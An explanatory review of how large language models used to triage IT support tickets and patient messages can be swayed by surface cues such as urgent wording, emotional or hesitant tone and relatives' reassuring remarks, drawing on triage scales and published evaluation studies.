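# Surface-cue shortcuts in LLM systems that triage support tickets, incidents and patients

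## What triage decides and what a surface cue is

Triage is the sorting of cases by how soon each one needs attention. Emergency nurses do it when patients arrive faster than staff can see them, and IT support desks do it with tickets, the written requests and fault reports that users send in. The order is meant to reflect severity, which is how much harm the underlying problem will do if it waits. Hospitals and IT departments have begun trying out large language models (LLMs) for triage. These programs, trained on huge amounts of text, can take a free-form description of a problem and return a triage level. Most of what an LLM receives in triage is wording, which is an uneven guide to severity because some people describe small problems in urgent terms and others mention grave ones only in passing.

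### The IT priority matrix

IT desks usually rate two things and look up the result. Impact is how many people or services a fault affects, and urgency is how soon they need a fix. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *Technical incident management guidance*, staff judge impact by the number of colleagues affected, the business function blocked, the seniority of those involved and any risk to sensitive data. They judge urgency by whether an immovable deadline is close, whether a workaround exists and whether the problem is getting worse. A small table then gives the priority:

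| Urgency | Priority if impact is high | Priority if impact is medium | Priority if impact is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | P1 | P2 | P3 |
| Medium | P1 | P3 | P4 |
| Low | P2 | P4 | P5 |

A P1 incident calls for a response within 20 minutes, while a P5 gets one within a working day and then sits in the backlog. Organisations differ in how they set priority from impact and urgency. The table in *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets* (Lê and Ait Bachir, 2025) gives the second-highest priority to a system-wide fault that impairs work without blocking it. The Cabinet Office would give that combination of high impact and medium urgency the highest priority.

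### The Emergency Severity Index

Most emergency departments in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Clinicians call the assigned level the patient's acuity. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out four decision points, which the nurse takes in order:

- A: Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now? If so, level 1.
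- B: Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or is there severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- C: How many kinds of resource will the patient need? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource; a blood test and an X-ray count as two.
- D: Are the vital signs outside the normal range (in an adult, for instance, a heart rate above 100)? If so, the nurse reconsiders the level.

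Levels 1 and 2 therefore identify patients in danger, while levels 3 to 5 sort stable patients largely by how much work they will make for the department.

### One ticket through the system

Suppose an office worker sends this ticket: "Hello, the nightly backup of the payroll database has ended in an error for the past nine nights. The last copy we could restore is from before that. Could someone take a look? Thanks."

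The ticket reaches the system as text plus record fields. The model that Lê and Ait Bachir trained on about 26,000 real tickets uses the title and description, the category, the department, the name and description of the equipment concerned, and the time between submission and the deadline for a fix. An LLM system can use the same information. A program puts the text and fields into a prompt, along with definitions of impact and urgency and an instruction to rate both. The program then extracts the two ratings from the LLM's short answer.

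IBM's *Ticket Priorities* describes service desk software that sets a ticket's priority from the matrix as soon as impact and urgency have values. GLPI's *Matrix of calculus for priority* explains that technicians using GLPI, another help-desk program, then work in order of priority. In GLPI's standard arrangement, the user states the urgency and a technician usually sets the impact, so at least one trained person looks at the ticket before it is queued. If an LLM supplies both ratings, the first person to read the ticket about the payroll backups is the technician who reaches it in the queue, after a wrong priority level has already caused harm.

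*TickIt* (2025) describes an LLM tool already in use at the cloud provider Volcano Engine, where it assesses whether support tickets need escalating. It handles hundreds of tickets a day, averaging more than thirty messages each. Its developers estimate that a human analyst would need about a minute per ticket to make the same judgement.

So far, people remain more involved in medical triage. Medical assistants or care coordinators typically look at patients' written messages before a physician does, according to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, and the shortage of such staff is one reason for the interest in AI tools that flag urgent messages. The large emergency department studies described below ran LLMs on old records, so the answers did not affect how long any patient waited.

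### Surface cues, shortcuts and flips

A second invented ticket in the same queue has the subject line "URGENT!!!" and the text "Please change the logo in my email signature to the new one."

The logo ticket is a P5 by the Cabinet Office's criteria because it affects one person, is cosmetic, and isn't getting worse. The backup ticket is arguably a P1. Payroll data is at risk, so the impact is high, and the gap in the backups grows every night. Ranking the logo above the backups is a serious error, and the first cause to suspect is the word in the subject line.

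"URGENT" is a surface cue, a feature of the wording or presentation that can change while the severity of the case stays the same. A shortcut is a decision rule that follows such a cue because it usually goes with severity. The rule "marked urgent, so high priority" usually works, because people whose systems are down do tend to write "urgent". It fails when the cue doesn't match the severity, as in both of these tickets. *TickIt* warns of both errors, noting that customers who exaggerate can trigger needless escalations and that a serious fault described blandly can be missed.

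The two tickets differ in almost everything, so a bad ranking doesn't show which difference caused it. Isolating the cause takes a minimal pair, which is two versions of one case that differ only in the feature being tested, such as the logo ticket with and without "URGENT!!!". If adding the word moves the ticket from P5 to P3, that change is a flip. The backup ticket can be tested the same way. If a system rates it P1 only when "URGENT" is added, the system is relying on the word, even though P1 is the right answer.

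*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) applies the same design to patients. The researchers gave gpt-4o-mini each emergency visit unchanged, with a positive remark added, and with a negative remark added, then compared the ESI levels it assigned.

A single flip is weak evidence that a cue changed the decision, because LLMs can give different answers to identical input. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, ran 40 emergency cases 20 times each through GPT-5.2 with identical input. On average, a case received its most common ESI level in 85% of its runs. A tester who ran each version of a minimal pair once would see some flips from this variation alone, so proper audits repeat the runs and use paired statistical tests.

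Ordinary accuracy figures do little to reveal shortcuts. In a typical set of tickets, the cue and the severity mostly agree, so a system that follows the cue scores well even though it could misjudge a serious ticket that is calmly worded.

### When wording is evidence

The definition of a surface cue is easy to state but hard to apply, because words that are irrelevant in one case can be evidence in another.

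Distress is the clearest example, because severe distress is itself an ESI criterion. The handbook's signs of it include an acute grief reaction, suicidal thoughts and behavioural outbursts at the triage desk, any of which can put a patient at level 2. A triage system may therefore be right to pick up a frightened tone in a patient's message. As a safeguard, the handbook has the nurse check the patient's report against what she observes, but an LLM with only the text can't do that. Pain scores have the same problem. A patient with an injured limb and pain of 10 out of 10 can wait if nerves and blood supply are intact, while severe pain from a kidney stone calls for level 2.

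Patients who are suicidal, homicidal, psychotic or violent belong at level 2, and a psychiatric history may help a nurse recognise such a state. But the Emergency Nurses Association warns that people with past or current behavioural health problems are especially exposed to bias and stigma at triage. The word "schizophrenia" in the record can be relevant when a patient is currently hearing voices, but it is no reason to take his chest pain less seriously.

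Deadlines are the difficult case in IT. The word "URGENT" adds nothing to the logo ticket, but "the payroll run starts at five o'clock" is information about when harm begins, although users can invent deadlines. The Cabinet Office's guidance counts an immovable deadline towards urgency. It also takes into account whether ministers or senior civil servants are affected, so a job title in an email signature is a legitimate input there, though it would be a surface cue on a desk without that rule.

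So no fixed list of surface cues holds everywhere. Anyone who builds a minimal pair has to argue, case by case and under the rules of that desk or hospital, that the edit didn't change severity. Deleting "URGENT!!!" from the logo ticket easily meets that requirement. Rewriting a patient's panicked message in a calm voice might not, and a changed triage decision could be a reasonable response to the lost information.

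### Two kinds of error and what they cost

A triage system can under-triage a case by assigning it less urgency than it needs, or over-triage it by assigning more. In hospitals, under-triage delays care and raises the risk of death and lasting harm, while over-triage uses up staff and beds that other patients need. Trauma systems therefore aim for at most 5% under-triage but accept up to 35% over-triage, according to *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025).

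In IT, under-triage can lead to lost data. If the backup ticket waits in the backlog and the disk fails in the meantime, the payroll records since the last good copy are gone. Over-triage is less dramatic, but a ticket rated too high because of an email signature can tie up many people unnecessarily. For a P1 or P2, the Cabinet Office sets up an incident team with a lead, a communications role, technical support and someone to document every step, then holds a formal review.

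Some evaluators build the asymmetry into their scoring. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) includes a rubric for ticket priorities that gives an answer one level off a base score of 80 out of 100, then subtracts up to 10 points for under-escalating a truly urgent issue or adds up to 10 for erring on the side of escalation. This is sensible, but it could also under-penalize a system that escalates tickets because they contain the word "urgent". Moving a case up the queue pushes others down, so a false alarm delays tickets other than the one being graded.

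Human triage is often wrong. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the triage levels assigned in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments with what later happened to each patient. They counted 32.2% of visits as mistriaged (3.3% under-triaged and 28.9% over-triaged). The low under-triage rate is a little misleading because critically ill patients are rare, and the assigned levels identified only 66% of them.

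### How accurate LLM triage is without a planted cue

Exact agreement is a crude measure on a five-level scale, because it treats a near miss and a disaster alike. Many triage studies therefore use quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement between two sets of ordered ratings, corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

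Here k is the number of levels. Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases rated level i in the reference and level j by the model, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. The weight wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the distance between the levels. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose two models each rate ten patients, two at each ESI level, and get eight right, so both have 80% exact agreement. The first model swaps a level 2 patient with a level 3 patient. Its average squared error is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. Unrelated ratings with the same spread would give an average of 4, so its QWK is 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95. (The (k − 1)² cancels out.) The second model swaps a level 1 patient with a level 5 patient, which sends a dying patient to the back of the queue. Its average squared error is (16 + 16)/10 = 3.2, and its QWK is 1 − 3.2/4 = 0.20.

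The largest evaluation to use this measure comes from a university hospital in Thessaloniki. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) used 39,375 emergency cases from June 2024 to July 2025, all of which physicians had triaged in person. They gave seven LLMs each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where recorded, without planting any cues. One fixed prompt asked each model to apply the ESI algorithm, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient needed admission.

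| Model | QWK | Exact agreement | Average difference from physicians, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | −0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | −0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | −0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | −0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | −0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | −0.15 |

A negative difference means that the model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, so all seven models leaned towards over-triage. The best QWK values count as moderate agreement. GPT-5 Instant has the smallest average difference but the worst QWK, so it must have made errors in both directions that partly cancelled out. DeepSeek's first place is less certain because the researchers had to drop 9.6% of its answers for breaking the required format, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The results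 also come from one hospital, with its own physicians' ratings as the reference, and developers have since replaced these models.

Newer models have had smaller or narrower tests. Heerschap and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 10,030 emergency patients whom the hospital went on to admit. It matched the recorded ESI level in 57.5% of cases, under-triaged 13.1% and over-triaged 29.5%. It put 67% of level 1 patients at a less urgent level, nearly always level 2. Some of that gap arises because the nurses had vital signs and could see the patient, while GPT-5.2 had neither advantage. Only 43 of these patients were at level 4 or 5, so the study provides little evidence about minor cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports a much higher score of 89.11% for six LLMs, but on 50 written cases. Half of them were emergencies, so a program that always answered "emergency"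 would have scored 50%.

Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, gave GPT-4 the histories of two patients at a time, and it picked the one with the more urgent ESI level in 89% of 10,000 pairs. That figure still circulates but is now of historical interest. Choosing between two patients is easier than assigning a level, and the sample had as many easy pairs (level 1 against level 5) as hard ones. Weighted to the hospital's actual mix of patients, the figure was 83%. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with children in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, and GPT-5-mini chose correctly in 73% of pairs.

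The Greek study also suggests what LLMs pick up from a case. Claude Sonnet 4 was good at sending patients to the eye clinic, with an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.87. It scored only 0.19 for the shock room, which takes patients by how ill they are, and 0.24 for the fast track for minor cases. Nedos and colleagues attribute the good results partly to the distinctive vocabulary of eye, ear and childhood complaints, and the poor ones partly to vital signs missing from the records. Both explanations are plausible, since the words of a complaint make an eye problem clear but often don't show how ill the patient is.

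## Emotional and hesitant tone in patients' messages

Some patients write to a clinic emphatically, while others hedge every symptom because they don't want to make a fuss. The most direct evidence on whether tone changes an LLM's decision comes from three studies published since 2025 by a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### Changing the tone and keeping the symptoms

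The researchers take a patient's message and have an LLM rewrite it in one of two styles. A "colorful" rewrite adds emphasis, with words such as "really" and "very" and sometimes an exclamation. An "uncertain" rewrite adds hedges such as "I think", "maybe" and "a bit". The symptoms, the dates and the patient's question should survive. An invented message might come out like this:

- Original: "My left calf has been sore and swollen since Sunday. Should I see someone?"
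- Colorful: "Wow, my left calf has been really sore and swollen since Sunday! Should I see someone?"
- Uncertain: "I think my left calf has been sore and maybe a bit swollen since Sunday. Should I possibly see someone?"

All three versions describe what could be a blood clot, and in every case the patient needs to see someone soon. But the versions aren't perfectly equivalent. "Maybe a bit swollen" is a weaker report of swelling than "swollen", and "really sore" is a stronger report of pain than "sore". The main objection to this kind of test is that it is hard to change the words around a symptom without slightly changing the symptom described.

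The strength of the rewrites also varies between studies. In the first, *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) asked the small model Llama-3-8B for exclamations like "good heavens" and "woah". One cancer patient's plain sentence about a rash came back starting with "Oh god". In the most recent, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o do the rewriting under much tighter limits, with at most one or two added words per sentence, no capitals and no "URGENT". In the example they gave GPT-4o to imitate, the colorful version of a post about arm pain differs from the original only by the word "really".

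### Five models and ten physicians

*Sense and Sensitivity* is the largest of the three studies and has the best human comparison. It asks for three yes-or-no decisions about each patient:

- Can the patient manage the problem at home?
- Does the patient need to come in to a clinic, urgent care or an emergency department?
- Does the patient need a test, a scan, a referral or some other medical resource?

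This is coarser than the ESI, but it's close to the decision a clinic has to make when a message comes in. The researchers built 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases and collected 7,356 annotations from ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Three physicians read each annotated scenario, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer on the original wording counted as correct for every version of the case.

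Only 590 of the scenarios are tone rewrites. They come from posts on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and from OncQA, a set of cancer patients' questions attached to record summaries that GPT-4 generated. The study's other two sources consist of exam-style case descriptions, which have no patient's voice to alter. Most of the remaining rewrites swap or remove the patient's gender, and they provide a useful comparison.

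On the original wording, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority in 91.7% of decisions, and individual physicians matched that majority in 90.5%. The physicians had a small advantage because each one's vote helped form the majority. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, two general models that anyone can download, came within a percentage point of the physicians. DeepSeek-R1-32B (78.1%) and MedGemma-27B (74.2%), which Google built for medical use, did much worse.

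The colorful rewrite made only small edits, but it lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15.9 for Qwen, more than 12 for DeepSeek and less than 4 for MedGemma.

The physicians' scores also fell, which complicates the comparison. On the Reddit posts, their score fell from 88.1% to 83.1% under the colorful rewrite, and Llama's fell by about as much, from 86.1% to 80.8%. Some of the physicians' fall is probably an artefact, because each physician's vote on the original posts helped define the right answer, whereas those who read a rewrite had to match a majority formed by colleagues. Swapping the patient's gender in the same posts lowered the physicians' score by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the colorful tone did, so tone itself may have mattered little to them. Tone affected GPT-4o more, lowering its score on those posts by 10.1 points, compared with 5.4 for the gender swap.

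### Cases where the physicians' answer held

One objection is that a rewrite alters the case, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite. If an edit had changed the case enough to matter for the decision, the physicians who read the new version would tend to answer differently, and the case would be excluded. If a model still changes its answer on the remaining cases, it is harder to attribute that change to a difference in the case itself.

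The filter removed 9% to 26% of the tone pairs, depending on the decision. The share was highest for self-management under the colorful tone, where the majority changed in 59 of 223 cases. The table shows each rater's accuracy on all the original cases, and then the change in percentage points on the cases that passed the filter, averaged over the three decisions.

| Rater | Accuracy, original wording | Colorful tone | Uncertain tone | Gender edits | All four rewrites |
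|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −5.4 | −5.4 | −1.8 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.9 | −5.9 | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −14.8 | −16.2 | −10.4 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −13.7 | −13.4 | −14.9 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −0.3 | +1.3 | −3.1 | −1.3 |

The last column gives the study's headline figures, which understate the effect of tone on GPT-4o because they average in the milder gender edits. GPT-4o's accuracy fell about three times as much when the tone changed as when the gender changed. Its worst result was on deciding whether to see the patient in person, where hedging lowered its accuracy from 96.0% to 86.6%. Overall, hedging reduced accuracy as much as emphasis did, and slightly more for Llama and Qwen.

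DeepSeek's row needs a different reading. It lost more from gender edits than from tone, so it seems to react badly to almost any rewriting, and its large drops under the two tones are weak evidence about tone in particular. Qwen is somewhere in between. (The gender edits cover all four sources and the tone edits only two, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.)

MedGemma looks like the steadiest model, but stability is only useful if the model is also accurate. A program that always gave the most common answer would never react to tone, and it would score about 84% or 85% on each decision, well above MedGemma.

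The filter's most important limitation is that it nearly guarantees a small change for physicians, because the researchers kept a case only if the physicians' majority judgment hadn't changed. The physicians' figure of +0.8 therefore can't show that they ignore tone. The filtered results can show that models change their judgments when physicians don't, but finding out how often physicians change theirs when models don't would require the reverse filter.

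A yes-or-no answer about whether a patient needs a visit can also hide a change in urgency, which triage has to judge. A physician might want to see the calf patient today after reading one version of the message and later in the week after reading another, but would answer "yes" both times. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged recommendation doesn't prove that two versions are clinically equivalent. They also note that an LLM wrote the rewrites, and patients who are actually frightened or unsure may write differently.

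Random variation is less likely to explain the drops because each model answered every version three times, with settings that kept randomness low, and the majority answer counted.

### More care or less

A clinic would want to know whether tone makes a model recommend more or less care, but the three studies seem to disagree. *The Medium is the Message* reports that models recommend less care after rewrites. *Sense and Sensitivity* reports that models already recommend too much care and often recommend even more after a rewrite. The other study finds no clear direction. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies counted.

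In the 2025 study, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med replied to each message in free text, as a doctor would. Llama-3-8B then extracted answers to the same three questions about home care, visits and resources from the replies. To allow for random variation, Gourabathina and colleagues compared the changes after a rewrite with the changes from running the original again.

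The colorful tone had the largest effect of the nine edits tested. It changed advice on self-management 12.9 percentage points more often than a plain rerun did, compared with 9.8 points for the uncertain tone. Replacing every full stop with an exclamation mark changed the advice 6.8 points more often than a rerun, putting everything in lower case 6.0, and putting everything in capitals 5.4. So perhaps half of the colorful tone's effect was just how these models respond to any change in the text. The colorful messages were also 10% to 15% longer than the originals.

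The finding about reduced care rests on a measure that counts changes in one direction only: towards home care, away from a visit, or away from a test. That is the more dangerous direction, but the same results also include a count of all changes, and subtracting one from the other gives an idea of what went the other way. For the colorful tone, in percentage points above a plain rerun:

| Decision | All changes | Towards less care | Remainder, towards more care |
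|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 12.9 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Come in for a visit | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Test, scan or referral | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |

The remainder is only an estimate that assumes both rates cover the same set of cases, as their definitions suggest. On that assumption, the colorful tone pushed advice on home care about equally in both directions, and most of the extra changes on tests and referrals were towards more care. This fits the study's finding that overall accuracy didn't change even though harmful errors rose. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as general brittleness and don't claim that any particular edit reliably moves decisions one way. Harmful errors still increased, with mistaken switches to home care 5.9 points more common under colorful wording than in a rerun.

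The second study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), gave 800 texts to 36 medical students as well as to four models, with three students reading each text. This time the models had to answer "yes" or "no" directly. They almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or other resources, for both the original texts and the rewrites. With averages so close to 0% and 100%, it was hard to tell which way the rewrites shifted the models' recommendations.

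The researchers therefore turned to mutual information, a measure of how much the answer to one version reveals about the answer to the other:

MI = Σ P(a, b) · log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

The sum covers the four combinations of "yes" and "no" answers to the original (a) and the rewrite (b). The students scored higher than the models for nearly all rewrites and decisions, and the researchers concluded that people are less sensitive than the models to tone and gender.

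That conclusion is weaker than it looks. If a student says "yes" to half of 100 cases, then after the rewrite changes five answers from yes to no and five from no to yes, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A model that says "yes" to all 100 cases both times scores 0, even though it never changed an answer, because constant answers carry no information. The models in MedPerturb gave nearly the same answer to every case on two of the three decisions, so they were likely to score low there however steady they were. The students were also an unreliable benchmark because they agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect). The physicians in the 2026 study agreed far more, at 0.80 or above on the same kind of scale.

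MedPerturb suggests that presentation can affect human readers too. When the students read an LLM's summary of a simulated consultation instead of the original case description, they recommended home care over 30% more and resources 20% less. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down clinical details, so wording alone may not explain the students' shift.

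*Sense and Sensitivity* also had models answer directly, and it counted errors in both directions. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewrites often made this worse. There were exceptions, such as Qwen, which made more harmful errors about home care under some rewrites. In two of the study's examples, the same hesitant tone shifted recommendations in opposite directions.

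In the first example, a patient with stomach pain writes that a spicy lunch is "probably why". The rewrite changes this to "could be contributing". Physicians saw no need for a test in either version. All five models matched the physicians on the original but recommended a test or other resource after the rewrite.

In the second example, a cancer patient has had difficulty and pain swallowing for a week and asks whether this is a side effect of treatment. In the rewrite, the patient mentions "some" difficulty and asks whether it is "likely" a side effect. Physicians wanted a visit and a test for both versions. After the rewrite, four of the five models no longer recommended either.

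The position of the hedge may explain the difference. In the stomach case, it weakens the patient's harmless explanation, which leaves more to investigate. In the swallowing case, it softens the description of the symptom and makes the harmless explanation sound more probable. Two hand-picked examples can't establish this, but if it's right, "uncertain tone" is several different cues whose effects would partly cancel in an average, and a clinic couldn't correct for tone by making a model more cautious overall.

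Comparing the studies cannot isolate one cause, because they also used different models, rewriting instructions and ways of extracting a decision. Tests with reassuring remarks from relatives also suggest that the form of the answer can itself affect the result.

### Accuracy on real portal messages

Clinics have practical reasons to want this kind of sorting. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports that a language-processing tool at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, which flagged high-priority messages, was right 81% of the time and sped up responses by nearly 17 hours. Studies of LLMs on real messages measure how often the models are right. The two described here didn't change the patients' wording, so they can't show how tone affected the models' answers.

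The more encouraging study is *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, by Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. It tested six LLMs on 503 messages that patients or their caregivers had sent to an epilepsy clinic between 2016 and 2020. Five neurologists had labelled each message as urgent or not. On the 384 messages where all five agreed, five of the six models caught every urgent one. GPT-OSS 20B, which a hospital can run on its own computers, caught 69% of them.

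The perfect scores are based on very few urgent messages. The reported confidence intervals imply that only 13 of the 384 messages were urgent, so a model that caught all of them could still have a true detection rate as low as 75%. Only 21% of the messages that GPT-5 marked as urgent were urgent. Requiring unanimity also removed 119 messages on which the neurologists disagreed, where a patient's manner could most easily sway a reader. When all 503 messages were included and the neurologists' majority judgment was the reference, GPT-5 still caught 98% of urgent messages, but GPT-OSS 20B caught only 57%.

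In their prompt, Moura Junior and colleagues told the models that messages may describe things that "may sound intense but are part of normal clinical triage", and asked them to judge medical urgency and ignore interpersonal tone. The instruction is sensible, but they tested no model without it, so we don't know whether it helped.

Results on a broader set of patients were far worse. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* used 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians found a clinical hazard in 165 of them. The prompt told the LLMs to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt, and they still missed most of the hazards:

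| Model | Hazards caught, of 165 | False alarms, of 1,835 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53 (32%) | 252 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 (30%) | 237 (13%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 (2%) | 10 (0.5%) |

Adding eight similar, correctly labeled messages to the prompt made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 miss more hazards. No tool or combination in the study caught at least 80% of hazards and also passed at least 80% of harmless messages. One workflow caught 94% of hazards, but it sent 878 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician, which saves very little reading. Several authors work for the company Waymark.

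The gap between 98% and 30% is too wide for the choice of model to explain. An epilepsy clinic sees a narrow range of emergencies, and a seizure is easy to recognise in a written message. The Medicaid hazards included mental health, substance use, pregnancy and children's overdoses. Physicians there also labelled hazards in general, which is a looser category than urgency in one specialty.

Everyday language may also have contributed to the missed hazards. Colloquial expressions appeared in 59% of the Medicaid messages but in only 20% of a comparison set that physicians had written for testing. The real messages also had a lower reading grade level, 4.6 compared with 5.8. These differences are a reason for caution about test sets written by doctors. Gourabathina made a similar point to MIT News about the 2025 study, saying that LLMs are often trained on exam questions and then used for very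 different tasks. But the two sets of messages describe different patients with different problems, so we can't attribute the missed hazards to slang.

Wording also affects how people handle messages, so a clinic that replaces human sorting with an LLM is replacing a process that already responded to style. Medical Economics reports on an analysis of 3.6 million portal messages to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham. Patients who opened with the clinician's last name got a reply from that clinician 38.7% of the time, compared with 25.7% for those who used no greeting. However, a personal reply isn't a triage decision, and patients who write "Dear Dr Smith" may differ from the others in ways that matter, such as how well they know their doctor.

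The results on tone are becoming dated. GPT-4o was already old when *Sense and Sensitivity* appeared in September 2026, and the other four models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. The Medicaid study is more current but didn't vary tone. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* is more recent still, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 among its six models. Some of its written cases contain misleading cues, but it didn't compare calm and anxious versions of the same patient. The MedPerturb texts and the students' answers are public, so testing newer models on the same pairs would take little effort.

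## Remarks that play symptoms down, and how the answer format affects the result

Patients often repeat other people's opinions of their symptoms, such as a husband's view that it's heartburn or a friend's story of having the same thing and recovering within days. Unless that person has noticed something the patient missed, the remark has no bearing on severity, so it is a surface cue. The best evidence on whether such remarks change triage comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health advice to the public. The test is better known for finding that the service under-triaged half of the emergencies. Other researchers have since argued that this figure depends heavily on the answer format used in the test.

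### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The 60 vignettes (short written cases) covered 21 areas of medicine.

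Each vignette ran under 16 conditions, which are all the combinations of four changes. The patient could be a man or a woman. The message could describe the patient as Black or leave race out, could mention that family or friends had played the symptoms down, and could mention a barrier to getting care, such as having no insurance. That made 960 replies, each in a fresh conversation. The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence level and exactly one letter:

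- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: make an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

It also told the service to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians set the reference answers from clinical guidelines. They assigned a single correct level to 30 clear vignettes and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other 30, which were borderline. On the clear cases, ChatGPT Health was more accurate in the middle of the scale than at either end. It was right in 93% of replies for B and 77% for C, the two middle levels, but in only 35% for patients who could stay at home and 48% for those who needed an emergency department.

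The widely reported 52% under-triage rate for clear emergencies comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Each scenario had two versions, tested under 16 conditions, which gave 64 replies in total. Of these, 33 under-triaged the patient, 28 of them in the asthma scenario. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies to these. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate would be 17%.

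The asthma replies are still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and the measurements included in one version suggested that the lungs were failing. One reply began "Right now you are not in obvious respiratory failure", citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Here the reassuring details came from the case itself rather than from a relative.

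### What the minimising remark changed

In borderline cases, the researchers counted how many replies gave a different triage level from the baseline reply to the same vignette. With the remark, 32 of 240 replies did (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without it (3.3%). The vignettes without the remark also varied in gender, race and barriers to care, so their low rate suggests that those differences and random variation together account for few of the 32 changed triage levels.

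The published effect is an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. From the raw counts, the odds of a shift are 8/232 without the remark and 32/208 with it, and the second is about 4.5 times the first. The published ratio is larger because it comes from a model that compares replies within each case:

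log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · remark + u

Here p is the probability of a shift, "remark" is 1 if the message contains the remark and 0 if not, and u represents each case's own tendency to shift. The odds ratio is e raised to the power β₁. Some cases hardly ever shift whatever the patient adds, and pooling them with the others lowers the ratio, so both figures are legitimate. The share of replies that shifted rose fourfold, so neither figure means that a shift became twelve times as likely.

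The interval starts at 3.7, which is good evidence that the remark had some effect, and the result survived a correction for the eight hypotheses the study tested. But the data fit a fairly modest effect about as well as an enormous one. The interval is wide because there were only 40 shifts, from 30 vignettes. The absolute numbers are easier to use. About one extra recommendation changed for every ten borderline messages with the remark.

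It's less clear which way the recommendations changed. According to the abstract, most shifts went towards less urgent care, but that majority is 21 of 40, and the 40 include eight shifts that happened without any remark. Of the 32 shifts with the remark, somewhere between 13 and 21 went towards less urgent care, and at least 11 went towards more. A system that simply believed the relative would not have made those 11 shifts towards more urgent care. As with the tone rewrites, the remark seems to have changed some decisions without reliably pushing them in one direction.

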